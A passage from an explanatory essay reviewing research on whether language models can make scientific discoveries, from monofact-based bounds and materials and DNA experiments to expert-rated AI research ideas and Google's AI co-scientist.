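Such disagreements are likely to persist even when the facts are clear. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted that experts would find it hard to agree on what counts as a scientific discovery by an AI. But Wyeth's position that there had been none no longer holds, because readers later added to Demski's thread AI proofs of open mathematical problems that meet the standard Wyeth had set. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note by an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes it as established that language models have made new discoveries in many fields and examines how much they have changed the overall pace. By its count of public discoveries, people are finding security flaws in software much faster than before and mathematical results somewhat faster, but the search for better-optimised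 solutions to technical problems has not sped up dramatically.

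## How the training data limit what a model can discover

To discover something, a model must produce a true statement that is not in its training data. Going beyond the data is also how a model comes to invent court cases and journal articles, so the mathematics of false statements is relevant to discovery. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) uses this mathematics to estimate how much a model can discover from a given body of data. The estimate depends on how many facts appear in the data exactly once.

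### Facts that appear only once

Researchers call a plausible but false statement by a language model a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model which predicts text well will hallucinate at a certain rate even if its training data contain no errors.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem is about arbitrary facts, which no rule could predict. For example, nobody could work out that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday without seeing the post that says so. But a model can get systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, right by learning a rule, as the modular addition network did with sums it had never seen. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic facts.

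One way to gauge how many arbitrary facts the training data have missed is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she saw only once. The estimate puts the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species at 20%. This is because exactly 20 of the 100 sightings are of species that don't appear among the other 99. Her next sighting is in much the same position relative to the log, so it has about the same chance of being new.

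In statistics, the missing mass is the probability that a new observation will be something absent from the sample. Kalai and Vempala use the term "monofact" for a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. They assume for simplicity that each document contains at most one fact, so the monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents. This rate estimates the missing mass, with an error that shrinks as the data grow.

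The other condition is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the pieces of information it produces with a given probability appear about that often in natural text. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models because it adjusts them to predict text accurately.

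Suppose that half of the posts about lunches in the training data describe a lunch that no other post mentions. About half of future posts will then describe lunches that are missing from the training data, so a calibrated model has to assign about half of its probability to such lunches. The training data don't show which of them took place. Since possible lunches vastly outnumber real ones, nearly all of the model's descriptions of new lunches will be false.

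In symbols, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

*f*(H) ≥ *μ* − CE − 3*e*⁻ᵐ/*δ* − √(6 ln(6/*δ*)/*N*)

Here *f*(H) is the probability that the model outputs a falsehood, *μ* is the monofact rate, CE is the calibration error (0 for a perfectly calibrated model) and *N* is the number of training documents. The number *m* measures how rare true statements are, with at least *e*ᵐ false statements for each true one. The last two terms are tiny for large datasets, so the model's rate of falsehood is at least roughly the monofact rate minus the calibration error.

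The rule predicts the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tried to turn the bound into an exact formula and found that the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its size and the data. The theorem also doesn't make every hallucination inevitable. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers can reduce hallucination by training a model further after pretraining, though this makes it somewhat less calibrated. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) treats whether a calibrated model must hallucinate separately from how often it does. The model must hallucinate once the missing mass exceeds a small error term, and the rate is then roughly equal to the missing mass.

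### Why discovery needs a frontier

Uzunoglu and colleagues define a discovery as a true statement that was absent from the training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model can hardly ever produce one. One of these assumptions, called regularity, is that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, given the training data. If there are *e*ᵐ falsehoods for each truth, an unseen statement has a chance of at most about *e*⁻ᵐ of being true. For *m* = 20, that is two in a billion. Changing how the model spreads its probability over the unseen statements would not improve those odds.

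Regularity is a fair assumption about strangers' lunches, but not about science. A chemist who knew only that sodium forms a salt with chlorine would have good reason to suspect that potassium does too. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that discoveries are neither arbitrary nor systematic, because scientists often reach them by abduction, and a guess can be well founded without being certain. They therefore divide all statements into three bands:

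- The observed band contains the statements in the training data. Statements whose truth the data already settle belong with it.
- The frontier contains unseen statements that the data make plausible but do not settle. Each has a probability of being true that lies between two numbers, *α* and *β*.
- The arbitrary band contains everything else, and regularity still holds there.

For the householder with the damp ceiling, the leaking drain and the leaking supply pipe were both on the frontier, and what her neighbour had for breakfast was in the arbitrary band. The frontier is a mathematical version of the second of the three questions, whether an idea went beyond what the material settled.

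A model that outputs frontier statements will produce both truths and falsehoods. Let *γ* be the average probability of truth among the frontier statements it outputs, counting each one as often as the model outputs it. The expected ratio of discoveries to frontier falsehoods is then

*γ* / (1 − *γ*)

Uzunoglu and colleagues call the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods the exchange rate. Since *γ* lies between *α* and *β*, the ratio lies between *α*/(1 − *α*) and *β*/(1 − *β*). If *α* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.5, a model will produce at best one discovery for each falsehood and at worst one for every nine. It can improve this ratio by sticking to safer statements, but then its discoveries will be smaller. They compare this with Newton's career, in which he put great effort into alchemy and searching for hidden prophecies in the Bible as well as physics.

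### How much a model can discover

The model's overall record will be worse than the exchange rate suggests, because some of its new statements will come from the arbitrary band, where almost everything is false. Uzunoglu and colleagues call the share that goes there the leakage, *ρ*. They then prove a ceiling and a floor for the expected probability that an output is a discovery, each of which holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

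ceiling = *β* × (*μ* + CE + √(3 ln(3/*δ*)/*N*))

floor = *α* × (1 − *ρ*) × (*μ* − CE − 3*e*⁻ᵐ/*δ* − √(6 ln(6/*δ*)/*N*))

A calibrated model assigns unseen statements a total probability about equal to the missing mass. The ceiling assumes that all of this probability goes to the frontier, where at most a fraction *β* of it is true. The floor assumes that only the fraction 1 − *ρ* goes there, and that at least a fraction *α* of that is true. The table gives invented values for a worked example.

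| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | number of training statements, one per document | 1,000,000 |
| *μ* | monofact rate | 0.2 |
| CE | calibration error | 0.05 |
| *α* | lowest probability of truth on the frontier | 0.1 |
| *β* | highest probability of truth on the frontier | 0.5 |
| *ρ* | leakage into the arbitrary band | 0.6 |
| *δ* | accepted risk that a bound fails | 0.05 |
| *m* | rarity of true statements in the arbitrary band | large enough to ignore its term |

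The square root in the ceiling is 0.0035, so the ceiling is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.05 + 0.0035), or about 0.127. The square root in the floor is 0.0054, so the floor is 0.1 × 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.05 − 0.0054), or about 0.006. Between 6 and 127 of every thousand outputs should therefore be discoveries.

That range is wide, and Uzunoglu and colleagues concede that *α* and *β* are difficult to estimate in practice. The bounds also don't prove that more monofacts lead to more discoveries. If the monofact rate in the example rose to 0.3, the range would become 0.010 to 0.177, and a model's discovery rate could fall from 0.10 to 0.05 while staying within the bounds. Calibration error widens the range in both directions, so the theory alone doesn't show that a poorly calibrated model will discover less.

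The proofs also assume that when the researchers group statements by the probability the model assigns them, no group contains both a frontier statement and one from the training data. This assumption may often fail, because a model might well assign a strong hypothesis about the same probability as a fact that appears once in its training data. The evidence that monofacts drive discovery therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

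### New materials and edits to DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues ran experiments in two fields. In materials science, a model had to work out a material's exact chemical formula from its elements, some of its properties (such as its stability and whether it conducts electricity) and the positions of the atoms in its crystal, without labels saying which atom was which. In one training example, the elements were iron, manganese, oxygen, phosphorus and antimony, and the crystal had 36 atoms. The answer was MnFe₃Sb₂(PO₄)₆, which contains 36 atoms.

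The training materials came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database. The test materials had formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. The researchers used two models with openly available weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, whose training data ended in June and August 2024, respectively.

In the genomics task, the model was told how a small change to a 200-letter stretch of DNA affected the stretch's ability to switch on a gene in three kinds of human cell. It had to say whether the change was a substitution or an insertion, where it was, and what the new letters were. In one example, the activity barely changed in two kinds of cell and dropped in the third, and the answer was to replace the G at position 100 with a C. Such a stretch has 600 possible single-letter substitutions, not counting insertions. The data came from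 laboratory measurements that Gosai and colleagues released in October 2024, after both models' knowledge cutoffs, and the researchers set aside a random part of the data for testing.

The researchers varied the monofact rate by choosing which examples went into training. For materials, they counted sets of elements rather than individual formulas. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for instance, both belong to the set hydrogen–oxygen. A set counted as a monofact if only one training material belonged to it. A DNA sequence counted as a monofact if it shared no more than 150 letters with any other in the training data. The monofact rates ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and all the training sets within each field were the same size.

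The models first learned to give answers directly, from 10,000 materials or 20,000 DNA sequences. They then trained on another 4,000 examples with written reasoning, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had produced with access to the correct answers. An answer counted as a discovery only if it matched the recorded formula or edit exactly. The researchers scored each model on a single answer and also on whether any of 16 attempts matched.

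Both models made more discoveries in both fields as the monofact rate rose. This held after each stage of training and under both scoring methods. The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b found the right material within 16 attempts, with and without the positions of the atoms.

| Atom positions given | Monofact rate 0 | Monofact rate 0.5 | Monofact rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
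| No | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

The gain was about 6.5 percentage points in both rows, mostly in the upper half of the range, so the atom positions did not cause it. The effect is real but moderate, since even a model that had seen no monofacts found more than a fifth of the materials. This result also shows that the experiment fits the theory only loosely. At a monofact rate of zero, the ceiling consists almost entirely of calibration error. But the theory applies to counts of repeated statements in a random sample, while the researchers counted sets of elements in samples they had assembled themselves. Pretraining had also already exposed the models to an unknown amount of chemistry.

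Discovery rose with the monofact rate even when the number of element sets was held constant. In this test, every training set contained 10,000 materials drawn from 5,000 element sets, and only the distribution of materials among them changed. A larger number of element sets therefore cannot explain the trend, though other differences in variety might. At a rate of 0, each element set supplied two materials, whereas at 0.4, the highest rate tested, 4,000 supplied one each and the remaining 1,000 supplied six each. The models therefore saw more isolated examples and also more large families of materials at the higher rate, and either could have helped. Letting the model reason for longer increased the number of discoveries at every monofact rate, but the trend remained.

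The trend disappeared when the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on the second-stage examples for three or five passes instead of one. Calibration error then grew with the monofact rate, and discovery stayed roughly flat. The extra passes helped when the monofact rate was low but hurt when it was high. A plausible reason is that the model starts to memorise examples it sees repeatedly, so a fact that appears once in the dataset no longer has the effect of a fact seen only once.

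The benefit also depended on having data from the right field. Models trained on materials did somewhat better when the researchers added DNA data with many monofacts, although the improvement was uneven. Models trained only on DNA did much worse at materials, and the monofact rate of their data made no difference. Monofacts do not seem to give a model a general ability to make discoveries.

Under the exchange rate, falsehoods should rise along with discoveries. That happened when the researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on materials they had held back from the 2024 database. But on newer materials, 98% to 99% of the model's output was absent from its training data regardless of the monofact rate, and a higher rate led to more discoveries and fewer falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain that the newer materials contain a different mix of elements, and their theorems apply only when training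 and test data come from the same distribution. This limitation matters for a theory of discovery because scientists often want to know about materials unlike the familiar ones. The result is also encouraging, since a model may be able to make more discoveries without producing more falsehoods.

The answers were probably new to the models. About 72% of the test materials came from sets of elements that never appeared in training, and before any training both models predicted the test files less well than the training files. However, somebody had already entered the materials in the database, and even a formula new to a database may already appear in the chemical literature. The clues also narrowed the choice. The model's success rate fell from 27.8% to 13.9% when it was given only the list of elements, and rose to 97.3% when the researchers supplied the full reasoning that Claude Opus 5 had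 written after being given the answer.

The models made guesses that their training data did not settle, and a fair number were right, but it took an answer key to tell which ones. In particular, scoring a model as correct if any of its 16 attempts is right assumes that somebody can pick out the right answer. Outside an experiment, a scientist would have to do that by making the material or calculating its properties.

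### The Novelty Horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, reach a much bleaker conclusion. They argue that a language model can only interpolate, which means filling in gaps between its training examples, and that it fails at tasks beyond a boundary they call the Novelty Horizon. A task lies beyond it if at least one of three things is true:

- The answer lies outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the region that weighted averages of the examples can reach. Averages of 10 and 20, for example, never reach 25.
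- The task requires causal reasoning that the correlations in the training data do not capture.
- The task depends on information from after the end of the training data.

In their view, more data or better prompts would not help with such a task, and a model would need a different design, such as one that includes a physical simulator.

The evidence comes from one electrical experiment and one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers asked the model to write a program that would generate ten minutes of readings from a short circuit. In one version they gave it only the normal voltage and current, and in another they described the whole procedure, including the diodes that limit the voltage. They compared the results with real measurements from an earlier study. They also asked the model to write out readings directly, without a program.

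The invented readings were unrealistic. With a 2.5-volt supply, the real short circuit settled at about 0.91 volts and 8.5 amperes. The program written without the procedure gave 2.5 volts and 50 amperes, and the one written with it gave 0.05 volts and 4.9 amperes. In the second program's data, current tended to fall as voltage rose, which is wrong for a simple resistor. Real sensor noise also drifts, so each reading resembles the one before, but the invented noise was nearly independent between readings.

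The finding that Kimuya and colleagues emphasize most follows from how the program calculated resistance. Their prompt asked for a "computed" resistance, and the program divided the voltage by the current. In the invented data, the resistance therefore matched the voltage divided by the current to within 10⁻¹⁶ ohms, compared with about 0.006 ohms in the real data. Kimuya and colleagues take this as proof that the model does not understand that voltage and current are separate, noisy measurements. But a spreadsheet that did the same division would show the same match, however noisy the two measurements were, and their appendix describes the program as adding independent noise to each.

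Their physical standard is also a poor test of whether data are genuine. They fitted every dataset to an equation for the circuit and expected an R² above 0.95 for the real measurements. The real measurements scored −0.063 and −0.027, so the equation predicted the voltage slightly worse than a constant average would have, though the model's readings fit far worse. The fit also put the real circuit's resistance at the lowest value the researchers allowed, although they treat hitting such a limit as a sign of fakery in the invented data.

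Even if every measurement had been sound, one model's failure on one circuit would not show what all language models are unable to do. The researchers also inferred from the circuit's unusual combination of parts that it lies outside the convex hull of the training data, but never calculated whether it does. They then used the model's failure to support the theory that predicted it.

The materials experiment counts against the strong form of the claim. Its test formulas entered the database after the models' training data ended, so they lie beyond the horizon under the third condition. Kimuya and colleagues predict a "catastrophic collapse" there, but gpt-oss-20b found more than a quarter of the formulas within 16 attempts, which is far from reliable but not a collapse. In their conclusion, Kimuya and colleagues claim only that current models show "strong limitations" on such tasks, and say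 they do not mean that models can never generate novel data.

The test also measured something other than discovery, because it asked for measurements from an experiment the model had not carried out. A physicist who had never touched the circuit could not have supplied the noise of that particular sensor either. Proposing a hypothesis about the circuit would have been a different task, and the paper itself places "initial hypothesis generation" within the horizon. The test supports only the narrower point that plausible numbers from a language model are no substitute for a measurement, which requires someone or something to run the experiment.

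### Systems that can check their guesses

Neither group tested a system that looks for evidence. Uzunoglu and colleagues calculate what a model can be expected to propose from a fixed set of training data. An agent that searches the literature, runs a simulation or orders an experiment gains information outside that set. The new information can make a hypothesis that started on the frontier nearly certain or nearly impossible, and the original exchange rate then no longer applies to it. Kimuya and colleagues exclude such systems by definition, because they hold that a model that calls on a simulator is no longer a pure language model.

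A model can make discoveries even when most of its hypotheses are false, if there is a reliable way to test them. Suppose that each hypothesis at the frontier of knowledge has a 10% chance of being true. If the model proposes 16 of them and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one is true is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Testing could then identify any true ones.

Reinforcement learning poses a similar problem for the theory. The theorems assume a fixed set of true statements, but in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own attempts, including false ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues leave open how the effect of monofacts changes over successive stages of training.

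## Research ideas by language models judged by experts

In the materials and DNA experiments, researchers could check the models' answers against known results. In open-ended research, nobody knows yet which proposals will work, so several groups have asked experts to judge the ideas that models produce.

### Blind ratings of new ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared research ideas from people and a language model in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They recruited 49 researchers to write one idea each and 79 to review ideas. Twenty-four people did both, but nobody reviewed their own idea. The writers, mostly doctoral students, had ten days and received $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for the top five ideas. Every idea had to be a new way of prompting a language model, which means wording or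 arranging the instructions it receives. The ideas covered seven topics, such as reducing bias and getting facts right.

The competing ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024. For each topic, the model searched for related papers, read some of their abstracts and wrote 4,000 short ideas. Software removed near-duplicates. The model then expanded the rest into full proposals and compared them in pairs over five rounds to find the best.

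Experts could rate human and AI proposals differently for reasons unrelated to the ideas, such as people choosing riskier topics than the model or writing in a livelier style. Si and colleagues therefore generated an AI idea on each topic that a person had chosen, gave people and the model the same instructions and template, and had a language model rewrite all the proposals in one style. Si checked by hand that the rewriting had not changed what people proposed. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the two kinds of proposal apart were right half the time, no better than guessing.

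The reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10. For novelty, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues analyzed the scores by review, by idea or by reviewer. The human ideas scored slightly higher on feasibility, 6.61 to 6.34, but the study was too small to show that this difference was real. When Si picked the best AI ideas instead of leaving the choice to the model, the average novelty score rose to 5.81.

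The human participants probably did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves, the halves agreed 56% of the time on which ideas belonged in the best and worst quarters, compared with 50% expected by chance and 72% for papers submitted to a major AI conference. A single idea's score therefore means little, although the averages are more reliable.

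The model also repeated itself. Of its 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct by the researchers' measure of similarity. The share of new ideas kept falling as it generated more, even though the researchers gave it the titles of earlier ideas and instructed it to avoid them. This limits the benefit of asking for more ideas. A batch is more likely to include a true one if the ideas are independent, because versions of the same idea will mostly succeed or fail together.

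### What changed when researchers carried out the ideas

People reading a proposal can only guess how it would turn out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study, 24 by the model and 19 by people. The researchers chose their topics but were randomly assigned an idea, without knowing its source. Each spent an average of 103 hours on the idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas. The table compares the ideas' average scores before and after they were carried out.

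| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost 1.0 to 2.0 points on every measure, significantly more than the human ideas, which fell noticeably only in the overall score. This erased the model's early lead. The AI ideas finished below the human ones, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance, so the follow-up doesn't show that people's ideas were better.

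The researchers made about three changes to each idea, to details such as the dataset or the sample size, and these did not weaken the ideas. In six AI proposals, they replaced evaluation by native speakers or other experts with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusion.

The main reason seems to be that the second group of reviewers saw the results. At the proposal stage, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One called the outcome of an AI idea "pretty hard to predict" and said it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects could see that a method barely improved on a simple alternative, needed a lot of computing power or had not been compared with well-known competing methods.

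The full-point drop in the novelty score is harder to explain, because carrying out an idea doesn't change how new it is. The second group of reviewers spent longer on each review, about 52 minutes compared with 32, and may have recalled more related work. Disappointing results may also have lowered their opinion of the ideas. Novelty and excitement scores had a correlation of 0.72 in the first study, so reviewers may not separate the two cleanly.

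### Looking for the sources

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to presume that 50 AI-written research documents contained copied work, and to look for the source. Thirty-six were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with the software from the 2024 study, four were examples printed in that study, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes complete research papers.

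The experts scored each document for similarity to earlier work. A score of 5 meant that the document's method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. These authors confirmed a score of 5 for seven documents and a score of 4 for five, which together make up 24% of the 50 documents. The share rises to 36% if it includes cases where nobody could reach the authors. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

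One of the confirmed copies, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", was an example from the 2024 study. It proposed a way to estimate how sure a language model is of its answers, and each part of the method corresponded to a part of a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues. The proposal used the name "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. The 2024 reviewers did not notice the copying and gave the proposal an average overall score of 6, compared with 4.85 for AI ideas in general.

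The software also failed to detect the copying, although it included a check for it. The model searched a database of papers, narrowed the results to the ten most similar and compared each with the proposal. It rejected only about 1% of proposals. To find out where such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had OpenAI's GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o was shown a disguised version next to its source, it recognised the copy about 89% of the time. When the model had to search for the source, the figure fell to 51% for Claude and 69% for GPT-4o. The academic search system OpenScholar and the plagiarism service Turnitin caught none of the 36 copies they were tested on. The checks therefore fail mostly at finding the source, probably because new terminology leaves a search little to match.

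Experts who presume copying may see it too readily, and in four cases the earlier authors lowered the score by two points or more. Gupta and Pruthi did not test proposals by people, so their study can't show that models copy more than people do. Reviewers in 2024 had complained that some human ideas were close to existing methods too. When a model's proposal matches an earlier paper, the model could have reworked a paper from its training data or reached the same method independently.

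### What a novelty rating can establish

A high novelty rating is weak evidence that an idea was absent from what the system had been given. It means that a few readers did not recognise the idea, but a model's training data contain far more papers than any of them has read. A low rating can be much stronger evidence that an idea is old, because a reader can name the earlier paper and anyone can compare the two. In the 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers for this comparison.

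Novelty ratings are even weaker evidence of whether an idea went beyond what the material settled, since an arbitrary pairing of two techniques may be new to everyone and still worthless. The reviewers' uncertainty is more useful, because if experts who know the literature cannot tell whether a method will work, the literature probably does not answer the question. Many of the model's proposals were therefore hypotheses in the full sense, because they made claims that an experiment could refute. The drop in scores suggests that some of the experiments had poor results.

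People spent more than 4,000 hours testing the ideas. Si and colleagues had also built an agent to run the experiments, but it often skipped or altered steps of the method under test. Models were also poor at judging untested ideas. In the 2024 study, the best of five automatic judges agreed with the human reviewers only 53% of the time.

According to *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), agents have since become much better at carrying out long experiments. But testing a hypothesis also means revising it when the results contradict it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after it was refuted in only 26% of cases.

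### Newer models and other sciences

Researchers have made similar comparisons outside computer science. *Can large language models generate novel scientific ideas?* (2026) presents AstroInsight, a system that proposes research on large astronomical datasets. Human experts and models both rated its drafts above 3 out of 6 for novelty, and on several topics its ideas equalled or surpassed human ones in originality and feasibility. However, the system includes a step in which experts validate its output, so the model did not produce these results alone.

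*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared one-page plans written by people and by models for eight projects that people had thought up. Human reviewers rated the two sets about equally, although they could tell which were which every time. AI reviewers gave the AI plans about one point more on a five-point scale, so it is risky to let models grade other models' ideas. Tests of this type may also be getting too easy. *AgentIdeaBench* reports that recent models can all produce a fluent, plausible hypothesis from a fixed reading list, so their scores cluster near the top.

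Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked 26 models for hypotheses about puzzles from recent papers, then asked the scientists who wrote those papers to judge them. The researchers gave the models each puzzle and its context, and excluded papers in which this material gave away the authors' hypothesis. More than 5,000 scientists supplied usable ratings. They were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel. How probable a hypothesis seemed also influenced them more than how new it was.

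The models rarely proposed null hypotheses, which state that an expected effect does not exist. Scientists proposed them in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often than that. For 90.6% of the papers that did contain a null hypothesis, no model proposed one. Bao and colleagues suggest that this comes partly from the training data, because scientists publish positive findings more readily than negative ones. A model that rarely proposes null hypotheses will miss some of the hypotheses that could correct a mistaken consensus.

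The evidence on variety is now mixed. Bao and colleagues found that ordinary chat models proposed hypotheses similar to one another, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, proposed hypotheses about as varied as the human authors'. Bisht and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they tested 12 models from four companies on 102 papers in materials science and biology. The models first had to infer a paper's hypothesis from a summary of its experiments. They then read the whole paper and proposed new hypotheses to extend it.

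The models should agree on the first task, which has a definite answer, but their proposals also clustered on the second, which is open-ended. For the materials papers, proposals by models from different companies had an average similarity of 0.64, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.72 for repeated proposals by the same model. Asking ten models for one hypothesis each, instead of one model for ten, raised the effective number of distinct hypotheses only from 2.9 to 3.6. Bisht and colleagues did not assess whether the hypotheses were correct. They also compared the models only with each other, and ten scientists who had all read the same paper might propose similar hypotheses too.

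### Rebuilding human hypotheses

Researchers can also ask a model for a hypothesis that scientists have already published, preferably in a paper too recent for its training data. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchBench*, do this with a decomposition that Yang's group had first used for chemistry in a system called MOOSE-Chem. It treats a hypothesis as a combination of a research background and one or more "inspirations", which are pieces of knowledge that nobody had yet connected with the problem:

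*h* = *f*(*b*, *i*₁, …, *i*ₖ)

Here *b* is the background, *i*₁ to *i*ₖ are the inspirations, *f* is the way of combining them and *h* is the hypothesis. The paper's example is backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust the weights of a neural network. The background was the problem of using data to improve a network with several layers. The inspiration was the chain rule of calculus, which gives the effect of one quantity on another through intermediate steps.

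A model can then work in stages. It picks one inspiration, drafts a hypothesis, picks another inspiration and revises the draft, and at the end it ranks the hypotheses it has produced. With 75 papers, this means choosing from 75 at the first step and 74 at the second, instead of searching all 2,775 possible pairs. The drawback is that every step must succeed. If a model has a 50% chance of picking each inspiration correctly and a 50% chance of combining it properly, it will reach a hypothesis that needs two inspirations only about 6% of the time.

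*ResearchBench* covers 1,386 papers from 2024 in 12 disciplines. An AI system divided each paper into its parts, and experts who checked 62 of these breakdowns found no major error in 57. For each paper, the models then had to find the two or three earlier papers that inspired it among 75 candidates. When GPT-4o could keep only three candidates, it found 46% of the inspirations, compared with 4% for random choice. Even when models were given the right inspirations to combine, the best model's hypotheses earned only 57% of the possible marks for matching the published ones.

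In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models summaries of two papers and asked for the main insight of a later paper that built on both. An example of such an insight is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which combined deep neural networks with learning from games against itself. An AI judge scored how closely each answer matched the real insight on a scale from 1 to 10, and its scores correlated well with those of two doctoral students. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75, a score that means an answer has the right topic but misses the core contribution. Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro did about the same. After reinforcement learning that rewarded closer matches, the small model scored about a third higher than Gemini 3 Pro, even in fields that this training didn't cover.

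Both tests rely on hindsight. ResearchBench included the right papers in the pool of candidates, and He-Yueya and colleagues supplied exactly the two that mattered. They also used a model to describe each later paper's insight as a combination of its predecessors, so the answers were recombinations by design. Contamination is possible too, because their test papers date from after July 2023 but Qwen3-4B came out in 2025, so some of them may have been in its pretraining data. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) warns that using a published explanation as the answer key can reward familiarity with the paper and favour one interpretation over others.

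In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested whether recombining existing ideas could anticipate later research. They divided 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring building blocks. One model learned which blocks fit together, and another learned which combinations existing researchers were likely to think of. Using only papers from before 2025, they selected less than 1% of the possible combinations. Combinations from papers published in 2025 turned up in this selection 35.9 times as often as chance would predict. Strictly new combinations were much harder to anticipate, turning up 3.24 times as often as chance would predict when the search favoured combinations that few researchers were in a position to propose. A match shows that somebody found the combination worth publishing, but doesn't show that it worked.

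If most human hypotheses can be rebuilt from a background and inspirations, we can't distinguish human discovery from what models do by where an idea's parts came from. But discovery still wouldn't be mechanical. The chain rule was centuries old before anyone used it to train a neural network, so the hard part was seeing that it was relevant, which looks easy in hindsight. Knowing the parts may also not be enough to tell whether the combination will work.

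The decomposition fits less well when a discovery requires dropping an assumption, as in what Boden calls transformation. One could list the chemistry of carbon chains as Kekulé's background and the ring as his inspiration, but that would leave out the assumption he had to drop.

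## Google's AI co-scientist and a hypothesis about how bacterial DNA spreads

Testing an AI system on a result that scientists have confirmed but not yet published avoids two problems. Experts can't tell whether a new hypothesis is true by rating it, and a model that reproduces a published hypothesis may have read it during training. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had a confirmed but unpublished result when Google asked him to try its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses to researchers.

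### Heads without tails

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, a protein shell packed with DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail attaches only to bacteria with certain molecules on their surface, so most phages infect one species or a few close relatives.

Phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or PICIs, are stretches of bacterial DNA that stay in a bacterium's chromosome until a phage becomes active in the cell. They then copy themselves and use the phage's parts to reach other bacteria, sometimes carrying genes that make those bacteria more dangerous. Most PICIs pack their DNA into heads made of the phage's proteins. Capsid-forming PICIs, or cf-PICIs, make their own heads but no tails. In 2023, Penadés's group reported that cf-PICIs use tails from phages.

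It was puzzling that the same kind of cf-PICI turns up in many species of bacteria, because a phage's tail should fit only the species that the phage infects. The researchers had assumed that a head gets its tail inside the infected cell, where the only tails come from phages infecting that cell. Their new experiments showed that heads also leave the cell without tails and attach to tails outside, which can come from phages that infect other species. The hybrid particle then injects its DNA into whichever species the tail fits. Imperial announced the finding and the AI test together in *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, after the journal *Cell* had published papers on both. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the team was still withholding the result because of a pending patent when Google's system received the question.

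### How the co-scientist works

Google built the first version on its Gemini 2.0 model. The system consists of several agents, which are copies of the model with different instructions, and a supervisor that divides the work among them. It proceeds roughly as follows:

1. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language and can attach documents.
2. A generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by staging debates between imaginary experts.
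3. A reflection agent reviews each draft as a journal's referee would. It looks for earlier publications of the same idea and checks the assumptions behind it one at a time.
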